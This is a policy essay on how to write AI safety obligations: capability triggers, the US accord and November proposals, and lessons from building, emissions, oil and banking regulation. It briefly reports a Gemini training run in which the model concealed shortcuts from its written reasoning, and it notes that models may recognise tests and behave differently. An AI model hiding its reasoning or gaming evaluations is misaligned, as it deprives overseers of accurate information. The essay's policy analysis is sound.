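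China wouldn't have to leave capability thresholds to companies. TC260 could write a threshold, the test for it and the matching safeguards into a national standard, as it did with 31 risks and a pass mark. A standard is easier to revise than a statute, so a mistaken threshold would do less lasting harm. The mandatory standard for AI agents, due by the end of 2027, could include such a clause for hacking ability, where tests such as the 32-step simulated attack already produce a score.

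### The White House accord and the November proposals

American policy in late 2026 offers a clear contrast between duties with and without a trigger. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text about a page long. It sets out four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports:

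1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

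These duties are process-based and apply to every frontier model at all times. The accord requires a company to monitor capability but sets no capability level that triggers further action. Suppose the first layer detects that a new model can complete most of a simulated attack on a company network, up from half for the previous model. The internal team confirms that the measurement was sound, the outside auditor agrees, and the board committee reads both reports. All four layers have worked, and the company is still allowed to release the model the next day. A strict committee might treat the result as an issue the company must fix, but the accord doesn't require the committee to do so.

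The accord addresses a weakness in the companies' own frameworks. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks, seven got zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. A capability threshold is of little use if only the people who want to release the model know the test result. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the accord "deliberately light-touch" and notes its vague reference to future laws or regulations. Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start".

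Two months later, on 30 November, both Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI proposed triggers. Amodei's essay outlines five principles for federal legislation. Several are fixed duties that would supply the information needed to apply a trigger. Companies would have to assess the risks "each time they commence training or internal deployment of a new frontier model". Government agencies or licensed organisations would also test models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. Deutscher adds that auditors would simulate cyberattacks to measure how well a company protected its weights, which is a performance-based test of a safeguard.

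The capability trigger in Amodei's outline comes under the last principle, on the pace of development. The government should stop companies from training or deploying a model that passes certain levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This differs from SB 53 in two ways. Every company would face the same consequence for crossing the threshold without safeguards, and none could soften it to "may consider". The trigger also applies to training, so a company couldn't keep building a model it had promised not to sell. The word "corresponding" suggests that the required protection should rise with the model's ability, as in a pair of risk and control indicators, but the outline doesn't specify levels for either.

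In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. They write that "Progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". This would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas under many existing frameworks someone first has to show that the model is dangerous.

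They also suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. Suppose a model predicts three words in a sentence one at a time, and gives the words that actually appear probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. This means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

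As a trigger, perplexity falls somewhere between compute and a capability evaluation. It measures what a model has learned rather than how much compute was used to train it, so it would catch an efficient model that fell below a compute threshold. It also takes little compute to calculate. But for a fair comparison, everyone would have to use the same secret text, since a model that had seen the text in training would score too well. Perplexity also doesn't measure any particular danger, so further training could make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary prose.

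Constantin says that Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity doesn't measure this, so someone would have to find the perplexity at which monitoring begins to fail, and it might differ between models. Google's 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a training run in which a penalty on the model's written reasoning led it to mention fewer of its shortcuts. Two models that predict text equally well could therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to monitor. Testing monitoring directly would be simpler, for example by having a model attempt forbidden actions and counting how many the monitors catch. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that passed it.

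Amodei's proposed "waiting period" would bar a company, for 60 to 90 days at first, from using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later models. A capability still triggers the duty, but the duty lasts a fixed number of days, so nobody has to judge whether safeguards are sufficient. Someone would still have to judge which improvements are significant. A company that improved its model in 20 small steps could argue that no single step was significant, even though together they made a very different model.

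For his forecast, Lifland makes the generous assumption that the waiting period would cover every small improvement from January 2027. In his group's model, a 60 to 90 day wait would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain. They also assume that companies can't avoid the rule by improving their models in small steps, so a drafter should probably define "significantly" by total improvement since the last model that completed its wait.

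Twelve days before the two proposals appeared, Leicht (2026) argued in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knew how to put such slowing into practice. He warns that if nobody works out the details now, policymakers will later adopt a flawed version. The November proposals confirm that the details are missing, since they agree on the form of the rule but leave out almost everything a company would need in order to obey it.

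Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but expects each use of that power to involve contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. In California's SB 53, by contrast, the threshold of 10^26 operations only determines which models the law covers, and developers may exceed it freely. Companies and inspectors could check compliance with a cap without agreeing on how dangerous any model was, but the cap would restrict a company with excellent safeguards just as much as one with none.

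## What the same kinds of rule have achieved in other industries

Governments used prescriptive, performance-based and process-based rules long before anyone wrote such rules for AI, and American bank regulators have used numerical triggers since 1992. Drafters can learn a good deal from the results, but the evidence is uneven. A new rule usually applies to a whole industry at once, so researchers have no unregulated firms to compare with the regulated ones. New rules also tend to follow disasters, after which firms might have become more careful anyway.

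### New Zealand's leaky homes

On 1 January 1993, New Zealand replaced its detailed building standards with a performance-based code, which required, for example, that a wall keep out water. The government wanted to help the economy by making the building industry more innovative and efficient, according to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*.

Many homes built in New Zealand between 1992 and 2002 had walls that let water in. *Building*, a British trade magazine, puts the number at 89,000, a quarter of all new homes. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the resulting liability. That is about 6 percent of the country's annual output, and is the lowest estimate in *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience*. The highest, NZ$33 billion, assumes that 110,000 homes cost an average of NZ$300,000 to repair or replace.

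The code was only one of several things that went wrong in this case, which has become a standard warning against performance-based rules. Builders were using untreated timber, which rots sooner when it gets wet. Extracts published by Laxon in the *New Zealand Herald* show that Don Hunn, who led an official investigation, thought the law behind the code reflected the laissez-faire philosophy of its time. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* adds that local authorities ran the system separately and had weak channels for reporting failures. The system's designers also relied on insurance and lawsuits to deal with bad building, but insurers can't price a danger that nobody has understood yet.

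The code required walls to keep out water, so a leaky building broke it almost by definition. A writer in the trade magazine Building Today defends the code on the grounds that not one leaky building complied with it. But officials had to approve a building before anyone could know how it would stand up to years of rain. The government had published "acceptable solutions", ready-made designs that counted as meeting the code. For outside walls, the original set covered only three types of cladding in outline and had almost nothing on windows. For any other design, the official had to predict whether it would work.

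New Zealand replaced the system in 2004 with one that was more conservative but still performance-based, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*. The government evidently thought it could fix this kind of rule without abandoning it. We can't tell how many homes would have leaked if the old standards had stayed in force while builders changed their materials and styles.

An AI duty to keep the risk of weight theft "acceptably low" has the same weakness as the New Zealand code, because nobody can observe the result when the developer releases the model. A drafter could publish security measures that count as sufficient and require outside approval for anything else. The measures would have to cover the systems that developers actually build, unlike the New Zealand designs, which did not cover the systems builders were using.

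The comparison does not hold for repairs. Builders had to repair each leaky house separately, but a developer that finds a fault in a hosted model can correct it for every user at once, unless someone has already copied the weights.

### Engines that passed the test

A regulator that can measure a result directly does not have to predict it, but firms can design their products around the measurement. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. The company evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, as The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* recounts. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the judgment against Volkswagen at $14.7 billion.

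In the 1990s, heavy truck engines sold in the United States had to pass a laboratory test that averaged their emissions across more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after a period on the road, their onboard computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix to make them more responsive, which increased emissions, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. The US Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading manufacturers in 1998, and they agreed to pay $83 million, then the largest settlement in the agency's history.

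Averaging can hide a problem even if nobody cheats. Suppose the limit is an average of 4 units across 13 driving conditions. An engine that emits 3 units in twelve conditions and 15 in the thirteenth averages 3.9 and passes. If the bad condition is steady motorway driving, where trucks spend most of their time, the engine will emit almost four times the limit for most of its working life. China's qualified rate, which pools 31 types of risk, has the same flaw.

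These case studies show that large companies sometimes game performance standards for years, and that a regulator can be deceived twice in much the same way. They cover only known failures, so they don't show how often firms game the standards.

A regulator can catch a car that meets emissions limits only in the laboratory by measuring its exhaust on ordinary roads. A regulator could similarly check a chatbot by sampling real conversations, removing personal details, and comparing the failure rate with the test score. If a model fails 2 percent of test questions about health but gives bad answers to 12 percent of similar questions from users, the test is probably misleading. This check works for everyday content, but it would be useless for finding out whether a model can help someone release a pathogen, because evidence from real use would come too late.

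AI testers also have a problem that the EPA didn't, because a language model may learn during training to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the test, so investigators could look for the code and the managers who approved it. Heavy fines would discourage deliberate cheating, but they wouldn't help an honest developer discover that its own model behaved differently when tested.

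### Fixed rules for paper mills and oil platforms

The EPA had much better results with a 1998 regulation for pulp and paper mills, known as the Cluster Rule. It was "technology-based", meaning that the EPA based its limits on what proven equipment and processes could achieve. Mills still had some choice of method, so the rule wasn't purely prescriptive, but the EPA had a particular technical solution in mind.

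Gray and Shadbegian compared the EPA's forecasts with what happened at about 150 mills between 1991 and 2009. The agency had predicted that releases of chloroform, a toxic by-product of bleaching pulp with chlorine, would fall by 99 percent, and they fell by almost exactly that. Toxic air pollutants fell by less than the EPA had predicted, and some of those reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. They compared mills before and after the rule, so they can't rule out that some would have changed their bleaching process anyway, though it would be a remarkable coincidence if all of them had done so on the scale the agency forecast.

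The EPA knew which chemical it wanted to remove, where it came from and how to stop its production. Some AI protections are similarly well understood. For example, security specialists already know how to limit the number of employees who can copy a file, and a regulator could require every frontier developer to do so. But nobody has an equally proven method for making a model refuse every dangerous request, so a rule that required today's best method could keep developers using it long after attackers had learned to defeat it.

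Britain's fixed rules for its offshore oil industry became outdated. Until the early 1990s, the government applied one rigid set of regulations to all installations and enforced it by inspection (*Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1991). The rules grew out of an onshore system from the 1930s. In July 1988, gas leaked on the Piper Alpha platform and exploded, killing 167 people.

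Government inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the disaster. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found their conclusions "in striking contrast" with the evidence he heard. The operator had still not replaced some of the platform's pipework, although the problem was long-standing.

Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp write in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* that the fixed rules in force before the Piper Alpha disaster had encouraged a "compliance mentality". Companies had little reason to study the particular dangers of their own platforms if they could satisfy the inspector without doing so. But poor inspection also contributed to the disaster, so it can't be blamed on prescriptive rules alone. A more thorough inspector might have found some of the faults under the same regulations.

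Providers under the Chinese standard could fall into the same habit, keeping perfect annotation records and a list of 10,000 keywords without asking what their newest model can do. The offshore rules became outdated over decades, but if AI time horizons keep doubling every few months, a detailed list of safeguards could be outdated before the first round of inspections is over.

### Plans that firms write for themselves

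Cullen made 106 recommendations, and in 1992 the British government adopted one of the most important as the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations. The operator of a platform must now write a "safety case" and submit it to the regulator for approval. The safety case must identify the major hazards on that platform, explain how the company controls them, and show that the company has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The government also transferred responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator.

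An early official review, the Health and Safety Commission's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), drew on five studies. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that the review estimated a fall of about 70 percent in the average risk to an individual worker, at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. The estimate rests on figures from a sample of operating companies, which had an interest in showing that their money was well spent. Around 80 percent of the cost of carrying out Cullen's recommendations went on better hardware, so some of the improvement may have come from equipment that a prescriptive rule could also have required.

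Acheampong and colleagues used a more objective measure, the number of recorded oil and gas leaks. Leaks are a reasonable stand-in for the danger of an explosion, since the Piper Alpha disaster began with a leak. After adjusting for the age, type, location and water depth of installations, they found that leaks fell by 3.2 percent a year between 1995 and 2011, or about 40 percent over the whole period.

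The result is fragile, however. Adding the price of oil to the same model shrank the estimated fall to 0.8 percent a year, which was no longer statistically significant. Another model, better suited to such uneven data, gave an estimate of about 5 percent a year with the oil price included, but the margin of error included no fall at all. The study also has no figures from before 1992 and no comparison group. Leaks probably became less common, but how much the safety case contributed is much less certain.

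HSE was not satisfied either, and set a target of cutting major and significant leaks by 10 percent a year, from 113 in 2001/02 to 67 in 2006/07. But HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* notes that the number had risen in recent years. In 2010 the industry set its own target of halving leaks by March 2013, and it achieved a 48 percent reduction, according to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*. As the thirtieth anniversary of the disaster approached, an HSE manager told Offshore Technology that minor leaks had become rarer but major ones were "not showing any discernible reduction". Acheampong and colleagues record a long decline in major leaks up to 2012, so the manager may have been describing a later plateau.

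In *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, an academic critic notes that safety in the British sector was normally good, but a few major disasters pushed up the number of deaths. A long quiet period is therefore poor evidence that a rule prevents such disasters. If a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha happened once every 30 years on average, any given 30 years would have a better than one in three chance of passing without one, even if the safety case did nothing.

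A safety case is quite close to what California now requires of large AI developers, with the important difference that those developers don't need anyone's approval for their frameworks. Leak records also give the oil industry a useful early sign of trouble. AI regulators could build a similar record from incident reports, for example by counting how often an agent gets past its restrictions, whether or not harm follows. But an engineer reviewing an oil platform's safety case can calculate how gas will spread and what will happen if it ignites, while someone reviewing an AI developer's case has no comparable science to use.

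American pollution laws provide a better test of process-based rules, because only some states adopted such rules. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants to study laws in 14 states that required plants to plan how to prevent toxic pollution. Bennear found that plants under these laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place.

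This is probably the strongest evidence for process-based rules, but it has weaknesses. A state that passes such a law may also have more diligent inspectors or more environmentally minded voters than its neighbours, and these could reduce pollution too. Plants also report the figures themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can check the reports. Suppose a plant releases 100 tonnes a year but reports only 70. If a new law leads it to cut its releases to 90 tonnes and report them honestly, its record will look worse even though it pollutes less.

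Early improvements may also not continue. A plant's first plan is likely to find the cheapest savings, such as fixing a dripping valve or eliminating an unnecessary solvent. By the fourth plan, the remaining options are more expensive, and staff may be copying last year's document and changing the date. Yearly reviews of an AI safety framework could follow the same pattern. A drafter could make copying harder by requiring each review to list the risks that the previous version missed and what the company has changed as a result.

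Industrial plants measure chemicals in the same unit, pounds, so researchers can compare amounts before and after a law takes effect, or between Ohio and New Jersey. AI developers have no common measure of the risks in their frameworks, so researchers would struggle to repeat Bennear's study even if half the states adopted California's law.

### Banks whose capital falls below a set level

The closest parallel to an if-then commitment comes from banking. A bank's capital is roughly what would remain for its owners if it sold its assets and paid its debts. Capital absorbs losses, so a bank with assets of $100 million and debts of $92 million can lose $8 million and still pay its depositors in full. After the bank failures of the 1980s, Congress passed a law in 1991 that requires regulators to take set measures as a bank's capital falls. The system, called "prompt corrective action", took effect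 in December 1992.

The table gives the original ratios, which still applied in 2011. Tier 1 capital is the most dependable kind, mostly shareholders' money. The two risk-based ratios give less weight to safer assets, while the leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with all assets. A bank that misses any of the minimums drops to a lower category.

| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
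|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 percent or more | 6 percent or more | 5 percent or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 percent or more | 4 percent or more | 4 percent or more | Limits on some unstable types of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8 percent | Below 4 percent | Below 4 percent | A plan to restore capital; limits on growth and new business |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6 percent | Below 3 percent | Below 3 percent | The same, plus limits on deposit interest rates and dealings with affiliated companies |
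| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2 percent of assets or less | | | Closure, generally within 90 days |

At first the system seemed to work very well. Aggarwal and Jacques (1998), in *Assessing the Impact of Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk*, report that 388 banks were in the three lowest categories at the end of 1991, 142 a year later, and only 48 by the end of 1993. Most of the fall came before the rules had been in force for a month, so banks seem to have acted as soon as they knew where the thresholds would be. The total number of banks also fell by about 950 in those two years, so some of the weak ones may have closed or merged rather than improved.

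Aggarwal and Jacques studied 2,552 banks, using 1991 as a control year to separate the effect of the rules from that of a recovering economy. Rising bank income explained part of the increase in capital. But banks below the "well capitalised" level generally raised their capital ratios more strongly after the law passed than they had in 1991, which suggests that the thresholds also had an effect.

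The financial crisis was a much harder test. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, each causing a loss to the deposit insurance fund. Another 25 banks failed without ever crossing a threshold. At the end of the period, only 30 of the 569 were open, out of the lowest categories and off the regulators' list of problem banks.

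The triggers came too late to make much difference. Nearly half of the failed banks had been below the threshold for two quarters or less when they collapsed. The median loss to the fund was 27.7 percent of assets for the 270 banks that had hit a trigger and 29.1 percent for the 25 that had not. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through the process, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

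Capital is a late signal because a bank can make bad loans for years before the losses appear in its accounts. Regulators often knew about the trouble much earlier. Of 252 failed banks that GAO examined, 82.5 percent had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before they failed. Those banks failed a median of 631 days after being put on the list. But putting a bank on a watch list didn't oblige the regulator to act. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure.

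*History of the Eighties* had already looked back at troubled banks from before the law and found that supervisors had mostly restricted them earlier than the capital triggers would have required. The thresholds were therefore useful mainly as a backstop for when supervisors hesitated. Regulators told GAO that they valued this, because the rules helped state officials close failing banks when others were pressing them to wait.

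GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers based on earlier signs of trouble. One candidate was the share of loans that borrowers had stopped repaying. In GAO's model, a one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 percent to 7.8 percent.

An earlier trigger also produces more false alarms. Suppose that 28 of 1,000 banks will fail in the next year, and that a new trigger flags 80 percent of them but also 10 percent of the healthy ones. Regulators would then intervene in about 120 banks, 97 of which would not have failed. This might be acceptable if regulators only asked each bank for a plan, but it would be absurd if they closed them.

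Twelve years after that report, in March 2023, two large banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, failed without first setting off any capital trigger. Their failures cost the insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had a capital ratio of 12 percent, above the average for its size, and Signature's ratio was 10 percent. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) explains that both had grown very fast and relied on deposits that customers could withdraw suddenly.

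Once again, examiners had found the weaknesses years earlier. The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, told its examiners to consider how many concerns were open and how serious they were, but did not say how many should lead to enforcement. It began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. Its officials defended the lack of firm criteria by saying that examiners need room to adapt to each bank and to new risks. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervised Signature Bank, pointed out that the warning signs of the last crisis might be irrelevant to the next.

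Both objections are reasonable, but in these cases the examiners used their discretion to wait. GAO asked Congress to consider triggers based on measures other than capital. GAO reports that Congress had not acted on the recommendation by February 2026.

An AI developer can avoid part of this problem, because a capability evaluation tests for a dangerous ability before anyone has used it to do harm. In principle, that gives an earlier warning than a bank's capital does. Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research is an exception because it is also a late signal. A drafter who can't avoid such a measure should pair it with an earlier one, such as the share of research tasks that AI systems complete without help.

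Sudden jumps are a problem in both banking and AI. Of the 270 failed banks that crossed a threshold, 40 percent skipped the first of the three lowest categories, so the milder measures never had time to work. A new model could likewise go from below a developer's first threshold to above its second between two tests. Developers therefore have to be well into their work on the second level's safeguards before any model reaches the first level.

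The most important difference is who controls the trigger. Regulations set the capital ratios below which a bank counts as undercapitalised, and a public body is obliged to act when a bank falls below them. The bank can't change the definition or decide whether it will be closed. Even so, the response often came too late. Under a voluntary safety framework, the developer chooses the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and decides what to do about it, usually while it has a product waiting for release.

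### Learning from damage that has already happened

Tony Barrell, who ran HSE's offshore division, remarked in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that it often takes a major accident to make industry and government see the shortcomings in their rules. He was explaining how Britain would carry out Cullen's recommendations, which followed the Piper Alpha disaster. Similarly, New Zealand tightened its building code after tens of thousands of homes had rotted, and Congress wrote the capital triggers after a decade of bank failures.

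Past failures also let regulators check whether a threshold is in the right place. GAO could compare the accounts of 295 failed banks with those of healthy ones and see which figures had differed a year or two earlier. Nobody can do this for AI models that help to cause a pandemic, because the data would have to come from the kind of disaster the threshold is meant to prevent.

The paper mills are a partial exception, because the EPA could measure how much chloroform they released and test the remedy without waiting for a disaster. AI developers can do some of this with laboratory trials and hired attackers. But these methods can't show how many people would use a new ability to attack others, a question the EPA never faced with chloroform.

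## How to choose a form for a risk that has not yet appeared

Someone drafting a duty for a future AI risk has no past disasters to help set a threshold. But the drafter often knows a good deal about the risk, such as how many companies it involves and whether anyone could repair the damage. Scholars of regulation have used facts like these to choose between types of rule for other industries, and most of their reasoning also applies to AI.

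### Five questions about the risk

A drafter can ask:

1. Can the regulator measure the harm, or something closely tied to it, before the damage becomes serious?
2. Are the firms alike, and is their technology stable?
3. How many times will people apply the rule before it goes out of date?
4. Could the harm be impossible to undo?
5. Will the safeguards take longer to build than the warning lasts?

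Coglianese and Lazer supply the first two questions, which help to decide what the duty should specify. Research, monitoring and enforcement cost a government money, so the choice of rule depends on what officials can find out cheaply. If these were free, any type of rule would work, because officials could write a perfectly detailed one and revise it whenever the technology changed. A performance-based rule suits a harm that officials can measure, because firms will then look for the cheapest way to reduce it. Measurement includes calculation, as when officials work out a factory's carbon dioxide emissions from the amount of fuel it burns. If officials can't measure the harm, but the firms have similar operations and technology that changes slowly, officials can find one good method and require every firm to use it.

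When the answer to both questions is no, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for process-based rules, because each firm knows more about its own operations than an official does. But firms also have to carry out their plans. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million. Planning is worth $100,000, so the firm will do it voluntarily if it costs $50,000 but not if it costs $150,000. At the higher cost, a law that requires only planning may be enough, since a firm that discovers a profitable change will want to make it. Massachusetts relied on this reasoning in a law that requires firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to carry out the plans.

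Many AI safeguards don't pay for themselves in this way. A developer that learns that tighter security would slow its research by a tenth has a good reason not to carry out its plan, so a law would have to require developers to carry out their plans as well as write them. Even then, drafters shouldn't expect too much. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, doubt that the results of such approaches are large or reliable enough to make them the main form of environmental protection.

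The third question comes from *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992). In Kaplow's terms, lawmakers settle the content of a "rule" before anyone acts, while a court or official settles the content of a "standard" when judging what someone has done. A 90 percent pass mark is therefore a rule, although it appears in a document called a national standard, and a duty to keep risk "acceptable" is a standard. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more each time someone interprets or applies them, so a detailed rule is a better investment if people will use it often.

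Suppose that a detailed rule costs $5 million more to write than a vague one, and saves the firm and the regulator $100,000 in each case. It pays for itself after 50 cases. Chinese regulators completed 446 filings for generative AI services in 2025, and at that rate the rule would pay for itself in about six weeks. If it applied to only 20 new frontier models a year, it would need two and a half years. If it then went out of date after one year, it would have saved only $2 million of the extra $5 million it cost to write.

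Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what the law wants if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. This matters even for a rule that few people will ever use, because the harm from one developer's generous reading of "acceptable" could exceed the cost of drafting a precise rule. The drafter doesn't have to settle everything at once. A ban on publishing the weights of any model above a biological capability threshold is simple to state and to check, so a law could include the ban and let officials decide later which tests to use.

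The last two questions help to decide when the duty should begin. If a regulator can order a company to correct a fault and compensate the victims, it can afford to wait and learn from mistakes. It can't do this with an engineered pandemic. Karnofsky considers if-then commitments a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, which may be easier to handle by noticing them and reacting. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.)

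A trigger also has to leave enough time to build the safeguards. On METR's trend, AI time horizons double every 3.6 months. If a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours and the safeguards take two years to build, the trigger has to take effect at about one hour. Almost every useful model would exceed that, so the developer might as well have an unconditional duty to start building. A trigger can still determine when the developer has to switch the safeguards on.

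### Begin with principles and add rules later

Schuett and colleagues used similar questions in 2024 to recommend how governments should regulate frontier AI. They also asked how well people understand the risks, whether anyone knows which behaviour would reduce them, and how closely firms' interests match the public's. They concluded that governments should begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks "to an acceptable level", and add more specific rules as knowledge improves.

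The recommendation depends on close oversight. Regulators would need the power to demand information and correct bad practices, and independent experts would test the models and check the developers' claims. A developer might have to submit a safety case before each release, and some officials might work permanently in its offices. Governments would also urgently need to build their own expertise.

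Schuett and colleagues thought that some duties were ready for detailed rules in 2024. One was the duty to share information with officials, who already knew roughly what they wanted from developers, while developers had commercial reasons to withhold it. But Schuett and colleagues wanted the law to remain fairly abstract about "responsible capability scaling policies", their term for company policies built on capability thresholds. At the time, people didn't understand many of the risks, attempts to set thresholds had only just begun, nobody had established the best way to test for dangerous abilities, and experts disagreed about which safeguards would be adequate.

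They also thought that legislators, regulators and standards bodies all lacked the expertise to write the thresholds, and that regulators should instead oversee policies written by companies, under legislation at least as specific as the Seoul commitments. California's SB 53 also lets developers set the thresholds, but it provides much less oversight because no official has to approve their frameworks.

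The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a government rejecting some of them might do better with more detailed rules.

| Assumption in 2024 | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast | Still true |
| Many safety practices are at an early stage | Less true of filters and monitoring, still true of capability thresholds |
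| Developers are best placed to invent better safety practices | Mostly true, though outside testers find many of the weaknesses |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Still true |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Less true of expertise, still true of information |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules | Doubtful for capability thresholds |
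| Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires | True of the largest companies, less clear for newer ones |

Government expertise has grown considerably. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, have run hacking tests on Kimi K3. Even specialists still have trouble getting information, as METR found with Anthropic's redactions.

The assumption about judging company practices is the most doubtful. METR had unpublished data and expert staff but still couldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarises Anthropic's experience as a failure to create consensus about how much risk its models pose, especially in biology. An official who has to judge a vague threshold will face the same disagreements, with less access. This favours settling more of the threshold in advance, even if the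 first version is crude.

Events have also supported the assumption about incentives. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post about Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, one critic contends that the promise always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought a pause was a good idea, because they could change the policy if they didn't. Another participant replies that anyone should expect a completely new kind of risk policy to change dramatically. Both may be right, and together they make a good case for having someone other than the company approve the changes. Poor incentives don't show whether rules or principles would be better, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, because a company can exploit the vagueness of a principle or comply with a rule only superficially.

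### Applying the questions to three risks

The table applies the five questions to three cases: content that Chinese law already prohibits, help with biological weapons, and loss of control as AI automates AI research. Loss of control here means AI systems act against their developers' wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

| Question | Prohibited content today | Help with biological weapons | Loss of control during automated AI research |
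|---|---|---|---|
| Can the regulator measure the harm in time? | Yes, by sampling answers | Only through a stand-in, such as a laboratory trial | Poorly |
| Are firms alike and their technology stable? | The services are alike, but the methods change | Only for some safeguards, such as basic security | No |
| How often will people apply the rule? | Hundreds of times a year | Perhaps a few dozen times a year | A few times in all |
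| Could the harm be impossible to undo? | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Will safeguards take longer than the warning lasts? | No, they already exist | Not for filters; probably for the strongest security | Probably |
| Which form fits? | A checklist built around a measured result | A capability trigger, with security work done in advance | Fixed duties now, with a trigger for stopping |

**Prohibited content** is the easiest case, and a capability trigger would add nothing to a checklist. An assessor can count bad answers, hundreds of providers need to know the pass mark, and a company can correct most faults after release. These conditions support the qualified rate in GB/T 45654-2025 better than they support the 10,000-keyword library, because the regulator can measure the result directly and methods of screening text keep changing.

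The questions don't show whether a government ought to prohibit the content. Coglianese and Lazer take the purpose of a regulation as given, and so does this procedure. A fixed test may be an efficient way to stop chatbots from criticising the Communist Party, but that doesn't make it right to stop them.

Choosing a form of obligation is harder for help with biological weapons because officials can't wait to count attacks. A trial in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory task is a substitute for measuring the harm. Coglianese and Lazer accept a substitute if it is closely correlated with the result that matters, but nobody knows how closely success at the task corresponds to success with a weapon. The trial is therefore good enough to trigger safeguards but not to prove that a model is safe.

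Frontier developers have different models and products, so a single prescribed misuse filter would suit some better than others, but their security needs are more alike. Toner and Fist (2023), who organised workshops on regulating frontier AI, considered protection against model theft the stricter requirement closest to being ready for law, because standards for secure software already existed. A drafter could prescribe these basic security measures for every frontier developer. Misuse filters could wait for the capability trigger, since Anthropic and OpenAI had working ones in 2025 and other developers can learn from them. Developers would have to start on protection against the best-equipped thieves long before the trigger.

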